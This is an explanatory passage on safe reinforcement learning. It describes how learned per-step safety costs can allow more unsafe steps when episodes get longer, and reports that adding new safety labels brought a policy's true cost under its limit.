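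A limit can also fail to transfer when the cost is right. In the earlier example, the learned costs of 0.98 per unsafe step and −0.02 per safe step allow 20 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. If the new task lasts 2,000 steps, the same costs allow 40, because every safe step subtracts 0.02 from the total. That is correct if people meant to limit the rate of unsafe steps, but not if they meant to limit the number. We can't tell which they meant from the original labels, since every labelled episode had the same length.

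New safety labels from the longer task could help. Li and colleagues found that new labels were useful even when the task stayed the same. On Goal, the policy's true cost was 22.7 when they trained the cost model only on the original data, and 18.5, below the limit of 20, when they added the 2,000 later queries.
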